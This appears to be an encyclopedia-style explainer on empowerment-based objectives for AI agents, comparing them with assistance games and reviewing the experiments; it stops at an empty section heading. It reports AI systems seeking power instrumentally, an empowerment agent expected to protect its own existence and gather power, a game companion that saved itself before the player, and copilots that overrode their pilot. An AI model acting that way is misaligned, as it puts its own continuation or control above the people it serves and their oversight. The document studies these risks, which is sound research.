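# Human empowerment as an objective for AI agents, under hard and soft optimisation

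## The idea of an AI agent that aims at human power

An AI agent with human empowerment as its objective acts to expand what people are able to do, whatever they turn out to want. Most work on making AI helpful has the machine pursue a person's wishes. A smaller group of researchers would have the machine expand people's ability to reach their goals and leave the choice of those goals to them. Their proposals belong to AI safety research and borrow from information theory and welfare economics.

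A small example illustrates most of the ideas. A person stands in a hall that opens onto a kitchen and a study. A locked door leads to two more rooms, a workshop and a library. A robot in the hall can pick up the key, which the person cannot reach. The robot does not know which of the four rooms the person wants. "Robot" here means any AI agent whose objective someone is designing, including one without a body, such as a program that helps people write code.

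### States, policies, goals and bits

A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment. Here it consists of where the person, the robot and the key are, and whether the door is locked. An *action* is something the person or the robot can do in one time step, such as moving one pace, picking up the key, turning it in the lock or waiting. The robot's *world model* lists the possible states, the actions available in each, and the probability of every state that may follow. If the lock is stiff, the world model might give turning the key a 90% chance of opening the door and a 10% chance of changing nothing.

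A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The robot's policy can depend on where the key lies but not on which room the person has in mind, because the robot never observes that. The person's policy does depend on it, since someone going to the kitchen walks differently from someone going to the study. A robot that has to predict people therefore needs a policy for them that also takes their goal as an input, and gives the probability of each action in each state for each goal they might have.

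In the simplest treatment, a *goal* is a set of states. "Being in the library" is the set of all states in which the person is in the library, wherever the key is. *Discounting* multiplies the value of reaching a goal by a fixed factor for every step of delay, so reaching it later counts for less. With a factor of 0.99, a room that the person reaches after ten steps counts for about 0.90 of one reached at once. If the robot is slow with the key and the walk takes sixty steps, the room counts for about 0.55. A factor near 1 reduces the value only slightly with each step, while a factor of 0.5 would reduce it to roughly a thousandth after ten steps.

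The amount of choice a person has is measured in *bits*. A person who can reliably bring about any one of *k* outcomes has log₂ *k* bits, so each doubling of the options adds one bit. If we count only rooms and ignore delay and mistakes, the person in the hall has two options while the door is locked, which is one bit. Opening the door gives them four options, or two bits. If the robot then blocks the doorway, they are back to one bit. If it also shuts them out of the study, they have zero bits, because the kitchen is the only option left.

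### Three aims for the robot

In the oldest approach, a designer assigns a fixed reward to each state, such as one point whenever the person is in the kitchen, and the robot acts to collect points. The robot then has no reason to touch the key, but it does have a reason to shut the study if it can, because that makes the person more likely to be in the kitchen. The designer could write a better reward for this hall, and then another for the next building. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, objected to this need to design and adjust such functions case by case. Developers of chat assistants now avoid much of this work by learning the reward from people's ratings of answers. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, point out that raters can be fooled into approving unhelpful behaviour, and that the training gives a model little reason to stay uncertain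 about what its user wants.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined an assistance game in which the human and the robot both receive the human's reward, but the robot does not at first know what that reward is. In the hall, the robot does not know which room the person wants. It might begin with a probability of one quarter for each of the four rooms and revise as it watches. Suppose that, under its model of people, someone who wants a far room walks up to the locked door with probability 0.9, and someone who wants a near room does so with probability 0.1. If the person walks up to the door, then by Bayes' rule the probability that they want one of the far rooms is 0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1), or 0.9, so the robot fetches the key.

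The robot's inference depends entirely on the two assumed numbers. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes this as a distinctive feature of assistance games, in which the robot's belief after one human action depends on the human's entire policy, including what they would have done had they wanted something else. As *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) notes, the game also gives the person a motive to act informatively, since a better informed robot is more useful to them. The person therefore has a reason to rattle the door handle, even if it takes some effort.

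An agent that aims at human power doesn't need to infer the person's goal. It scores the locked hall at one bit and the open one at two, so it fetches the key, unlocks the door and gets out of the way, whichever room the person has in mind. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) trained a simulated robot that learned this sequence in a grid of cells. The follow-up, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), sets the strict condition that the robot neither knows nor forms beliefs about anyone's actual goals, and works instead from the set of goals people might have.

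With no information about the person, the assistance-game robot would also open the door, because half of the rooms the person might want to reach are behind it. The two robots behave differently once they have evidence about what the person wants. After watching the person go to the library every morning, the assistance-game robot could turn on the lights and set out the books in advance. The robot that counts reachable rooms would still treat the library and the workshop alike. This makes it less useful, but it cannot steer anyone based on a wrong guess about where they want to go.

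### Why not simply work out what people want?

Heitzig and Potham offer two reasons for this trade. People's goals change, and nobody can infer them uniquely from behaviour.

The second reason is mathematical. Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of recovering a reward function from the behaviour of an agent that pursues it, and *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lists three ways the answer can fail to be unique. A reward that is the same everywhere makes every behaviour optimal, including the one observed. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number does not change the behaviour an observer would see. And the observed behaviour may be optimal under two really different rewards.

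The rescaling is harmless for a helper, because the best way to help stays the same. But two different rewards that recommend the same behaviour can mislead it. Someone who wants to use the library but has given up because the door is locked will settle in the study, as will someone who wanted the study all along. A robot that infers from this that the person prefers the study will leave the key where it is, so the door stays locked and the robot treats each further day in the study as confirmation. A robot that instead tries to increase the number of rooms the person can reach avoids this mistake, because unlocking the library adds a room whether or not the robot has seen the person try to enter it.

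The theory only partly supports this argument. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021), which Heitzig and Potham cite for non-identifiability, confirms that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward. But it also proves that when an agent's choices include a particular kind of randomness, an observer can recover the reward up to a constant by seeing the agent pursue it in sufficiently different environments or under two different discount factors.

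A second difficulty, which more data does less to solve, is that the robot needs a theory of how wants turn into behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the true relationship as practically impossible to capture fully with a simple model. It also sets out how far behaviour can depart from the standard models before the inferred reward is wrong.

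The fact that goals change is probably the weaker reason, because assistance games don't require fixed preferences. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) analyses a version in which the human's private state is indexed by round and both partners learn as they play. Heitzig and Potham also write that assistance games require a true utility function that exists and is identifiable. The identifiability requirement seems too strong, since a robot unsure which of four rooms is the goal can still see that the key is worth fetching.

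Assistance games are no longer limited to toy problems. Earlier experiments had fewer than twenty possible goals, but Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistance game in the video game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. In it, an assistant helps to build a house whose plan it has never seen. A simulated human builder working alone completed about 71% of the target house with 200 block placements and removals. With the trained assistant, the pair completed about 80%, and the simulated human made only 158 placements and removals. Real players also needed fewer actions with the assistant, and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human assistant.

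A robot that aims at human power has a real but limited advantage over one that infers a person's goals and pursues them. It never commits to a theory of what the person wants, so it cannot act on a wrong one. It still needs a theory of how people behave, because it must predict what the person would do under each possible goal to judge which goals they could reach. Errors in that theory damage both designs. Heitzig and Potham present it as a working hypothesis that a completely goal-agnostic robot is sufficient. They also sketch a compromise in which the robot weights possible goals by a slowly learned estimate of how likely each one is. Depending on how fast it learns, such a robot falls anywhere between the two designs.

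### Power for the robot and power for people

The word "power" has a bad name in AI safety because agents with many different goals can benefit from gaining power. The robot in the hall, for example, might have a fixed reward for delivering parcels, sweeping floors or watering the plants in the workshop. None of these rewards is for holding the key, yet with nearly any such reward the robot does better if it has the key, and better still if nobody can take it away. Researchers use the term "instrumental power-seeking" for acquiring control as a means to some other end. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that optimal policies tend to seek power for the agent.

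*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) discusses that theorem alongside a less dramatic concern. People may lose control through many small, unremarkable handovers to machines, even if no machine tries to take control.

An AI agent whose stated goal is human power differs from one that gathers power as a means to another goal. For example, a robot with this goal scores higher when a person can reach more rooms, and holding a key adds to its score only if the key opens doors for that person. The fear of power-seeking machines understandably leads people to this idea. If almost any objective gives an agent some reason to take control away from humans, then the objective should include human control from the start. Heitzig and Potham name power-seeking as one of the dangers that prompted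 their 2025 paper.

But human power is an objective too, and a capable agent will find means to it. A robot that keeps the key to a door can let people through again tomorrow, but not if somebody has dismantled it. Turner's result therefore raises the same question about this agent as about the parcel carrier. The researchers who proposed the agent expect it to protect its existence in many circumstances, and they accept that it might gain more power for itself than it passes on. They consider it debatable whether that is bad when people's power is also rising.

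The score may also measure the wrong thing. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who compare three measures of a person's power, do not claim that any of them is a safe objective by itself. They recommend using one estimate, which developers could compute from a deployed system's logs, only as a monitor, because rewarding a system on its own measurement corrupts the measurement. One can accept that human power is worth tracking and still doubt that a strong optimiser should pursue it.

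### From one agent's control to many people's power

The idea began with an agent's control over its own surroundings. Klyubin and colleagues observed in 2005 that sugar for a bacterium, rank for a chimpanzee and money for a person all bring more options, and they proposed a common measure, empowerment, defined as the most information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry into what it later senses. Salge and Polani (2017) applied the measure to people in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*. Their robot chooses actions that keep a human's empowerment high, though it also maintains its own empowerment and the human's influence over it. In 2020, Yuqing Du and colleagues trained assistants with an approximation of human empowerment added to the reward, and Vivek Myers and colleagues scaled the approach up in 2024. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applied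 it to language models, which learn to write the predictable stretches of text and leave the decisions to the person. In August 2025, Heitzig, at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and Potham, an independent researcher, replaced the information measure with one that counts the goals a person can attain and combines the result across many people and over time. They derived a revised version from explicit axioms in August 2026.

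An objective ranks the robot's possible actions but doesn't specify how strictly the robot must choose the highest-ranked one. With the same human-power score, a robot may always take the best-scoring action (hard optimisation) or choose at random, with better-scoring actions more likely (soft optimisation). Heitzig and Potham choose the soft version in case the score misses some part of power that full maximisation would ruin.

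## Empowerment as the influence of actions on the future

Counting the rooms a person can reach works only when each action has one possible result. Locks stick and people slip, so a general measure has to handle chance. Klyubin and colleagues took their measure from information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948 to calculate how much information a noisy communication line can carry. They treat the agent's choice of action as the message, the world as the line, and what the agent later senses as the signal received at the far end.

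### Mutual information and its maximum

*Entropy* measures how uncertain an outcome S is before anyone sees it. Its formula is H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s), with the sum running over all possible outcomes s. Four equally likely rooms have an entropy of 2 bits, and a single certain room has an entropy of zero. The conditional entropy H(S | A) is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains, on average, once we know which action A the person took. The difference between the two is the *mutual information* between action and outcome:

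I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

This is the average number of bits that the action gives an observer about the outcome. It works equally well in reverse, as the number of bits that the outcome gives about the action. Written out in full, it is

I(A; S) = Σ p(a) p(s | a) log₂ [ p(s | a) / p(s) ]

where the sum runs over all pairs of actions and outcomes, and p(s) is the overall probability of outcome s.

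The world determines p(s | a), the probability of each outcome after each action. The person's habits determine p(a), how often they take each action. Someone who does the same thing every time produces zero mutual information, however many doors stand open. To measure what they could do, Klyubin and colleagues set the habits aside, consider every possible p(a), and keep the largest mutual information that any of them gives. Information theorists call this maximum the *channel capacity*, and it is the definition of empowerment:

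E = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

Empowerment varies by state because an action's effects depend on the state in which the person takes it. For *n-step* empowerment, A is a sequence of n actions and S is the state after the last one. The person chooses the sequence in advance, without using anything they might observe along the way. In the original definition, S includes only what the agent taking the actions can sense. If you can make a particular neuron fire but never perceive the effect, that ability adds nothing to your empowerment, even if a neurosurgeon can observe the neuron firing.

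Suppose a person faces four buttons, each of which always opens a different door. The mutual information between button and door is greatest when they press all four equally often. The outcome then has an entropy of 2 bits, and knowing the button removes all of it, so empowerment is 2 bits. If all four buttons open the same door, the outcome is certain whichever button the person presses. Mutual information is then 0 bits for every distribution p(a) over the buttons, so the person has no influence on the outcome even though they have four actions.

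Suppose there are two buttons and two doors, and each button opens the wrong door 10% of the time. If a person presses the buttons equally often, H(S) is 1 bit. Knowing which button was pressed leaves −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits, of uncertainty, so empowerment is about 0.53 bits. An error rate of 10% therefore removes almost half of the score. At 50% the score is zero, because the choice of button no longer affects which door opens. At 100% the score is 1 bit again, because someone who knows that the buttons are swapped can open either door.

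### Computing it in small worlds

In a world without chance, counting the reachable outcomes is enough. With chance, somebody has to search for the best p(a). The usual method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto published independently in 1972. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment – An Introduction*, describe a procedure that amounts to this:

1. Give every action the same probability.
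2. Work out how likely each outcome is overall under those probabilities.
3. For each action, compute d(a) = Σ p(s | a) log₂ [ p(s | a) / p(s) ]. This is large when the action leads to outcomes that are otherwise rare.
4. Multiply each action's probability by 2 to the power d(a), rescale so that the probabilities add up to one, and go back to step 2.

The average of d(a), weighted by the current probabilities, is the running estimate of empowerment. The computation stops when that estimate barely changes.

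A person at a locked door can either wait or turn a key that works half the time. If the two actions start out equally likely, the door ends up open a quarter of the time. Waiting gets a d of about 0.42 and turning the key about 0.21, because turning the key has the same result as waiting half the time. The probability of turning the key falls from 0.5 to 0.464, then to 0.441, and settles at 0.4, where empowerment is 0.32 bits, compared with 0.31 at the start.

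The gain is tiny in this case, but *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) gives an example where it is large. An agent has 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. If the agent takes them all equally often, the mutual information is about 0.08 bits, as if it had almost no choice. A single round of the algorithm gives the odd action half of the total probability, which raises the mutual information to 1 bit, the correct value for two distinct options.

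The starting probabilities must all be above zero, because multiplying a probability of zero leaves it at zero. According to *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment* (2019), the method converges from any such start at a rate of 1/N, where N is the number of rounds.

Channel capacity is hard to compute in larger worlds because there are so many action sequences. Five possible moves give 3,125 sequences of five steps, nearly ten million of ten steps and about 95 trillion of twenty. In the version of the algorithm that Jung and colleagues use, the computation in each round grows with the square of that number. The algorithm also needs the probability of every outcome after every sequence, and nobody has these probabilities for settings such as a kitchen or a conversation. With continuous quantities such as position and speed, the capacity would be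 infinite without noise, because an agent could in theory encode unlimited information in the decimal places of a position. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) describes channel capacity as "notoriously expensive to compute", and researchers who train assistants use approximations instead.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers et al., 2024) drops the maximisation. It defines *effective empowerment* using the mutual information between the human's current action and the state a random number of steps later, under the policies that the human and the robot actually follow. Effective empowerment is the discounted sum of this quantity over time. Recorded behaviour is enough to estimate it, whereas true empowerment requires knowing what would happen under behaviour that nobody has shown.

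Empowerment and effective empowerment can differ widely. Someone who can enter any of four rooms but always goes to the kitchen has 2 bits of empowerment and zero bits of effective empowerment. If they went to the kitchen and the study equally often, they would have 1 bit of effective empowerment. For the same actions and outcomes, effective empowerment can never exceed empowerment, because empowerment is the maximum over all possible ways of behaving, including the person's actual behaviour.

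### What agents do with their own empowerment

In the early experiments, the agent's only goal is its own empowerment. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, also 2005) maps empowerment over an infinite grid on which an agent can step in four directions or stay put. After n steps, the agent can be in any of 2n² + 2n + 1 cells. Its 3,125 five-step sequences lead to only 61 cells, so its five-step empowerment is log₂ 61, or 5.93 bits, wherever it starts.

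They then put a box on the grid. If the box can't move, it blocks some paths, and empowerment near it drops to as little as 5.86 bits. If the agent can push the box, empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can finish in the same cell with the box in different positions. An agent that acts to increase its empowerment would therefore approach a box it can push and avoid one it can't, although the formula has no term for boxes. When the agent could push the box but not sense it, empowerment was again 5.93 bits in every cell.

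In a 10 by 10 maze, an agent can reach between 11 and 46 cells in five steps, depending on where it starts, so its five-step empowerment ranges from 3.46 to 5.52 bits. The cells with the highest scores tend to be closer on average to the rest of the maze, so an agent that looks only a few steps ahead would still find its way to central places. But the result depends on the horizon. With one step, an agent in a cramped room can score as high as one in an open field. With a hundred steps, an agent in the maze could reach every cell from any other, so all cells would score log₂ 100 bits. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", in which an all-powerful agent has no reason to prefer one place to another.

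The best-known demonstration uses a pole hinged to a cart, a standard exercise in control engineering. In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) let an agent push the cart left or right with a fixed force. At each step, the agent predicts the state each push would lead to and calculates that state's ten-step empowerment, using the pole angles that would result from all 1,024 possible sequences of ten pushes. It then chooses the push that leads to the state with higher empowerment. This balances the pole, even though the agent isn't given balancing as a goal.

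This follows from the formula. Once the pole leans past a critical angle, it falls within ten steps whatever the agent does, so all 1,024 action sequences have the same outcome and empowerment is zero. Near the upright position, different pushes leave the pole at many different angles, so empowerment is higher. States in which the pole leans to one side while swinging back quickly score up to 0.07 bits more than upright, but the agent can't reach them by its own pushes. The balancing therefore depends on what the cart can physically do as well as on the score.

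Jung and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simulated taxi on a grid of 25 cells. Central cells have high empowerment because the taxi can go anywhere from them. Empowerment also rises at the cell where a passenger is waiting, and at the passenger's destination once the passenger is in the car, because the taxi can change the world there by picking up or dropping off the passenger. A programmer would give the taxi these pickup and destination cells as subgoals, but here they come from the dynamics alone.

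All of these agents seek states with many possible outcomes, which raise H(S), and reliable control over those outcomes, which lowers H(S | A). They also avoid anything like death, after which every action has the same effect and empowerment is zero. They use the p(a) that attains the maximum only to score states, and don't draw their actions from it. Salge and colleagues note that an agent won't go to the state its designer wants if that state has low empowerment. They also report that two agents in a shared world, each maximising its own empowerment, sometimes end up in situations where one can gain only at the other's expense. This is a good reason not to have a helper maximise its own empowerment, but a robot can use the same formula with the person's actions in place of its own.

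### Does it measure a person's power?

Some evidence suggests that people notice their level of empowerment. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) cites studies of a control task in which people associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when it was high. The controls in such a task are presumably relevant to the participants' goals, but empowerment does not measure that relevance.

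The formula counts all outcomes that a person can distinguish, including those nobody could want. Klyubin and colleagues noted this in 2005 and considered it desirable. Evolution under this measure would remove the eyes of a creature living in darkness, but a creature that could produce a flash would keep both its eyes and the flash, whether or not they were useful. For a robot that serves a person, the same property can be harmful. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues constructed a case in which the robot can let the person control either a board of seven switches that only change position or the controls for reaching four goals. At each of three steps, the person can flip one switch or none, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. With the goal controls, the person can reach any one of the four goals at the first, second or third step, or never reach one, which gives 13 histories,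 or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximises the person's empowerment therefore connects the useless switches and blocks all four goals. The gap grows without limit as switches or steps are added.

The example assumes a list of goals that leaves out the switches, though someone might like flipping them. Still, human goals are usually coarse. We care whether a room is clean, not where each speck of dust lies, yet the dust can be arranged in an enormous number of distinguishable ways. A designer could leave the dust and the switches out of S, just as Klyubin and colleagues left out the box. But then the designer is deciding which outcomes matter, and the measure loses much of its appeal, which was that it needed no list of goals.

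A milder form of the mismatch appears even without useless switches. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random one-step environments with 50 states each, in which every outcome was a possible goal. They ranked the states by empowerment, and again by a score that rises with the person's chances of reaching each goal. The average rank correlation was 0.58, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. In these favourable conditions, empowerment is a fair guide to what a person can attain, but it often ranks the wrong state first.

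Another weakness is that the maximum assumes a user who never makes a mistake. A door with a keypad that accepts one code out of 10,000 has a capacity of 1 bit, the same as a door with a handle, because some p(a) enters the right code half the time, whether or not the person knows it. A robot that scores itself on this measure therefore gains nothing by telling the person the code, although that would be the most helpful thing it could do. For this reason, Heitzig and Potham object that empowerment leaves out bounded rationality, the limits on what people know and can work out. They add that it has no rule for combining the power of several people. They prove that in a simple one-step setting their own goal-based measure is at least the channel capacity if the person is fully rational, but this no longer holds once the model of the person includes mistakes.

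The original formula can also underestimate empowerment. It assumes that people choose a whole sequence of actions in advance and can't adjust it as they go, but someone whose key sticks will notice and try again. Versions that allow for such feedback give higher values but take more computation, and they still assume that people know perfectly how the controls work.

The p(a) that achieves the maximum is also an odd model of a person. In the hall with all four rooms open, it chooses each room with equal probability. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call it a randomisation device, and point out that someone with N possible goals never needs more than log₂ N bits of the channel, however much it can carry. This does no harm when the maximum is only used to score what the world permits. It becomes a problem when a robot works to raise the maximum, because most of the increase may be capacity that no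 purposeful person would use, as with the 9-bit switchboard.

Effective empowerment uses real behaviour instead of rolls of a die, but it then gives higher scores to more varied behaviour. While recordings of many people with different goals still contain that variety, a single person with a settled aim can score the same as someone with no choice. Someone who wants to be in the library every day and walks straight there scores zero bits, as does someone for whom every other door is locked.

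## Assistants trained to raise one person's empowerment

Salge and Polani put a person's actions into the formula in 2017. They wanted a substitute for the Three Laws of Robotics, which Isaac Asimov invented for a 1942 story. Under those laws a robot must not harm a human or let one come to harm, must obey human orders and must protect itself, and each law gives way to the ones before it. They objected that robots cannot interpret a word like "harm", which people themselves dispute in court. In place of each law they proposed a channel capacity that a robot could in principle compute:

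- *Human empowerment* runs from the person's actions to what the person later senses, and stands in for the First Law.
- *Human-to-robot transfer empowerment* runs from the person's actions to what the robot later senses, and stands in for the Second Law.
- *Robot empowerment* runs from the robot's actions to what the robot later senses, and stands in for the Third Law.

A robot that seeks high human empowerment should keep out of the person's way, remove obstacles and stop threats. In one simulation, a laser bars the person's path but cannot hurt the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot blocks the beam, but only if the person is close enough to get past within the few steps that the calculation covers. A robot that seeks high transfer empowerment stays where the person can affect it. Transfer empowerment also rises when the robot responds predictably, because the person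 can then steer the robot with their movements. The robot's own empowerment falls to zero if it breaks, which gives the robot a reason to avoid damage.

These aims can conflict. Salge and Polani describe a computer-game companion that acts on a weighted sum of similar quantities. When enemies threatened both the companion and the human player, it first escaped its own death, which left the player with a minor wound, and only then dealt with the threat to the player. If a robot instead gave human empowerment strict priority, it would never get round to the other two quantities, because some tiny gain in human empowerment is nearly always available. Salge and Polani conjecture that human empowerment alone would be enough over a long horizon, since a robot that expects the person to need it tomorrow has a reason to stay intact today. They did not test this, and their own simulations only map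 the scores of different positions in small two-dimensional worlds.

### Helpers in grids and games

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, trained assistants on a task reward plus human empowerment multiplied by a weight. In their first test, a program plays a person who heads straight for a goal square but has heavy blocks in the way. The robot can move the blocks and does not know the goal. It estimates the person's empowerment by simulating 1,000 runs and taking the logarithm of the number of different end states. A rival robot infers the goal from the person's moves. These are the results of 100 trials with the person shut in at the centre of the grid:

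| Robot | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidate goals, one of them right | 100% | 2.57 |
| Goal inference, two candidate goals, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Goal inference, every square a candidate | 50% | 2.27 |
| Empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Goal inference fails when the robot puts a block on the goal square. The person then waits next to the block, which gives the robot no new evidence about the goal, so the block stays where it is. The empowerment robot avoids this failure, but it takes longer because it clears space in general rather than the route the person needs.

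Counting end states doesn't work when positions are continuous, and the existing estimators were too slow for an assistant that learns alongside a person. Du and colleagues therefore simulated ten random runs from each state for their test with real users, and used the variance of the end positions as a proxy for empowerment. This variance reflects noise as well as the person's influence, so it is a fair proxy only if the noise is about the same everywhere.

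Twenty people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the pilot fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A copilot program could override their controls. Two versions of the copilot received a reward for landing at the right site, though neither could see the site. One also received the empowerment bonus, and it learned to steady the craft. People landed successfully in 33% of attempts with this copilot and 17% with the other. They also rated the copilot with the bonus higher for making parts of the task easier, at 6.4 against 5.55 out of 7. They reported more control over the craft with it too, but that difference was not significant after correcting for the number of questions.

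The weight on the empowerment bonus was only 0.001. When the weight was too high, the copilot tended to override the pilot and hover, and the craft never landed. This is expected, because a craft on the ground has few places left to go, so landing lowers the bonus.

Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, wanted a helper that could learn by watching, without a simulator. Another trained program, the leader, stands in for the person. They estimate how much choice the leader has in three ways: the number of states it can reach within n steps, the entropy of its state after n steps, and the entropy of its next action. State entropy alone omits the term H(S | A), so it matches mutual information only where each action has a single possible result. Where results are random, a leader moved about by chance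 would appear to have a lot of choice.

In one grid, the leader must pass through a door to reach an apple, and the door stays open only while the helper stands on a switch. Helpers with a long horizon and a high discount factor held the door open. In a second grid, the apple lies at the end of a corridor and the leader needs no help. A helper with a high discount factor but a short horizon blocked the corridor to keep the leader out of a dead end, where it would have few moves. With a horizon of 12 steps, the helper stayed out of the way. Franzmeyer and colleagues also ran the method from *AvE* in these grids, and it behaved well in both only with a horizon of two steps. The horizon, which the designer sets in advance, can therefore determine whether such an assistant opens paths or blocks them.

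The larger tests used only the entropy of the leader's next action, which takes little compute. In a foraging game where two agents must stand on either side of an apple to eat it, the leader did about as well with this helper as with one that shared its reward. In a game of tag, three helpers learned to shield the leader from its pursuers, and the leader was caught less often than when the helpers were rewarded directly for its safety. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest that this is because the leader's choice changes at every step, whereas captures are rare and so give the helpers less to learn from. However, the helpers' score in both games was computed directly from the leader's policy, and nobody has that kind of access to a person.

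### Learning the estimate from experience

Random simulation becomes less useful as the world grows, because most random behaviour leads nowhere of interest. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* replaced it with a learned estimate of effective empowerment, which works as follows:

1. Record a state, the actions of the person and the robot, and a state some random number of steps later.
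2. Train a neural network to pick the true later state out of a batch of others, given the earlier state and both actions.
3. Train a second network on the same puzzle without showing it the person's action.
4. Subtract the second network's score from the first's, and give the robot the difference as its reward.

The difference approximates the logarithm of a ratio. Suppose someone in a kitchen reaches for an onion. If seeing this raises the probability that they will soon be at the stove from 30% to 60%, the ratio is 2 and the reward is 1 bit. The average of this logarithm over many actions and later states is the mutual information between them. Researchers call the training method *contrastive* learning because the networks learn to distinguish real futures from unrelated ones.

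The team first used the block-moving grid from *AvE*. With two blocks, the older method learned faster, but both eventually performed about equally well. With five, seven or ten blocks, the contrastive method did much better, and the older one did worse than a robot that moved at random. The second test used Overcooked, a two-player cooking game, with a program trained by imitation playing the person's role. The table gives the average reward in three kitchens.

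| Kitchen | Contrastive empowerment | Reward inference | *AvE* method | Random robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The most informative comparison is with the random robot, which beat reward inference by a wide margin in the cramped room and roughly matched it in the other kitchens. The contrastive method did best in every kitchen, but its lead over the other trained robots is partly due to how badly they did.

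The same work contains the first formal link between empowerment and what people want. Let E be effective empowerment and J the average reward that the person achieves over all the goals they might have. Let β be how strongly the person favours better actions, and e the constant 2.718. For a discount factor close enough to 1,

√E ≤ (β/e) · J

This means that a person with high effective empowerment also does reasonably well on average. The proof assumes that every state remains reachable and that the person's possible rewards are spread evenly over all states. The second assumption is strong, since it treats every arrangement of the dust in a room as equally likely to matter. The result also concerns an average, so the person may still do badly at the one thing they want. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a family whose choice to have a child leaves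 them fewer places to go on holiday. An assistant should not prevent that choice, even though it narrows the family's options.

### Writing the obvious code and stopping

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* extended the idea to an assistant that suggests code while a programmer types. A familiar complaint about such assistants is that the programmer accepts a large block of code, then spends time fixing the one assumption the assistant got wrong. The paper's solution is an assistant that ends its suggestion where the programmer has a real decision to make.

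The training needs only finished programs. The researchers cut each program at a random point and had a language model work out how probable the actual continuation was, one token at a time. (A token is the fragment of text that such models read and write.) They kept the longest continuation that satisfies

−log₂ p(continuation | text so far) < η

and trained the assistant to write exactly that much. With η at 0.32, the continuation must have a probability above about 80%. Suppose the next tokens have probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.98 and 0.30. The first three together have a probability of 0.88, so the assistant learns to write them. The fourth would reduce the total to 0.27, so the assistant learns to stop and leave that token to the programmer.

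The link to empowerment is that the mutual information between the programmer's next token and the later text cannot exceed the entropy of that token. Predictable text has low entropy, so a programmer who types it has little influence on what follows and loses little if the assistant types it instead. But unpredictable text does not always have much influence. The name of a variable can be hard to predict and make no difference to the program, yet the assistant will stop there just as it stops at a choice between two algorithms. The assistant never estimates or maximises anybody's empowerment, and the researchers use the idea only to select the training examples.

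In the main tests, a large language model played the programmer on 554 competition problems. It wrote up to ten tokens at a time and accepted or rejected each suggestion from the assistant, a smaller model with 8 or 14 billion parameters. The baselines were the same smaller models without further training, sometimes with a cap on suggestion length, and models trained on continuations of fixed or random length. The table shows the share of problems solved.

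| Model playing the programmer | Assistant | Empowerment training | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 8B | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 14B | 24.9% | 17.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 8B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 8B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 14B | 17.0% | 10.1% |

The standard errors are between one and two percentage points, so the improvement in the second row could be due to chance, but the others are clear. The abstract reports an average gain of 192% over a fine-tuned baseline. That figure matches only the first row's gain over the model trained on the next 20 tokens. Across all six rows, the average gain over that baseline is about 107%.

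Two features of the set-up make the method look better than it is. Each assistant had trained on programs written by the same model that later played its user, so it could predict unusually well what the user would type. The comparison also doesn't include a simulated programmer working alone, so the results show that this assistant is better than the others, but not how much any of them helps.

The results also show that the acceptance rate is a poor guide to usefulness. With Llama 3.3 as the programmer, untrained assistants limited to ten tokens had more than half of their suggestions accepted, a much higher rate than the empowerment-trained assistants had, but the programmer solved fewer problems with the untrained ones. The researchers therefore also used a score that gives a correct program 0.999^(0.1r + 0.5w), where r is the number of tokens read and w is the number written. A correct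 program that took 400 tokens of reading and 200 of writing scores 0.87. The empowerment-trained assistants had the highest average score in all six pairings.

### Eighteen programmers

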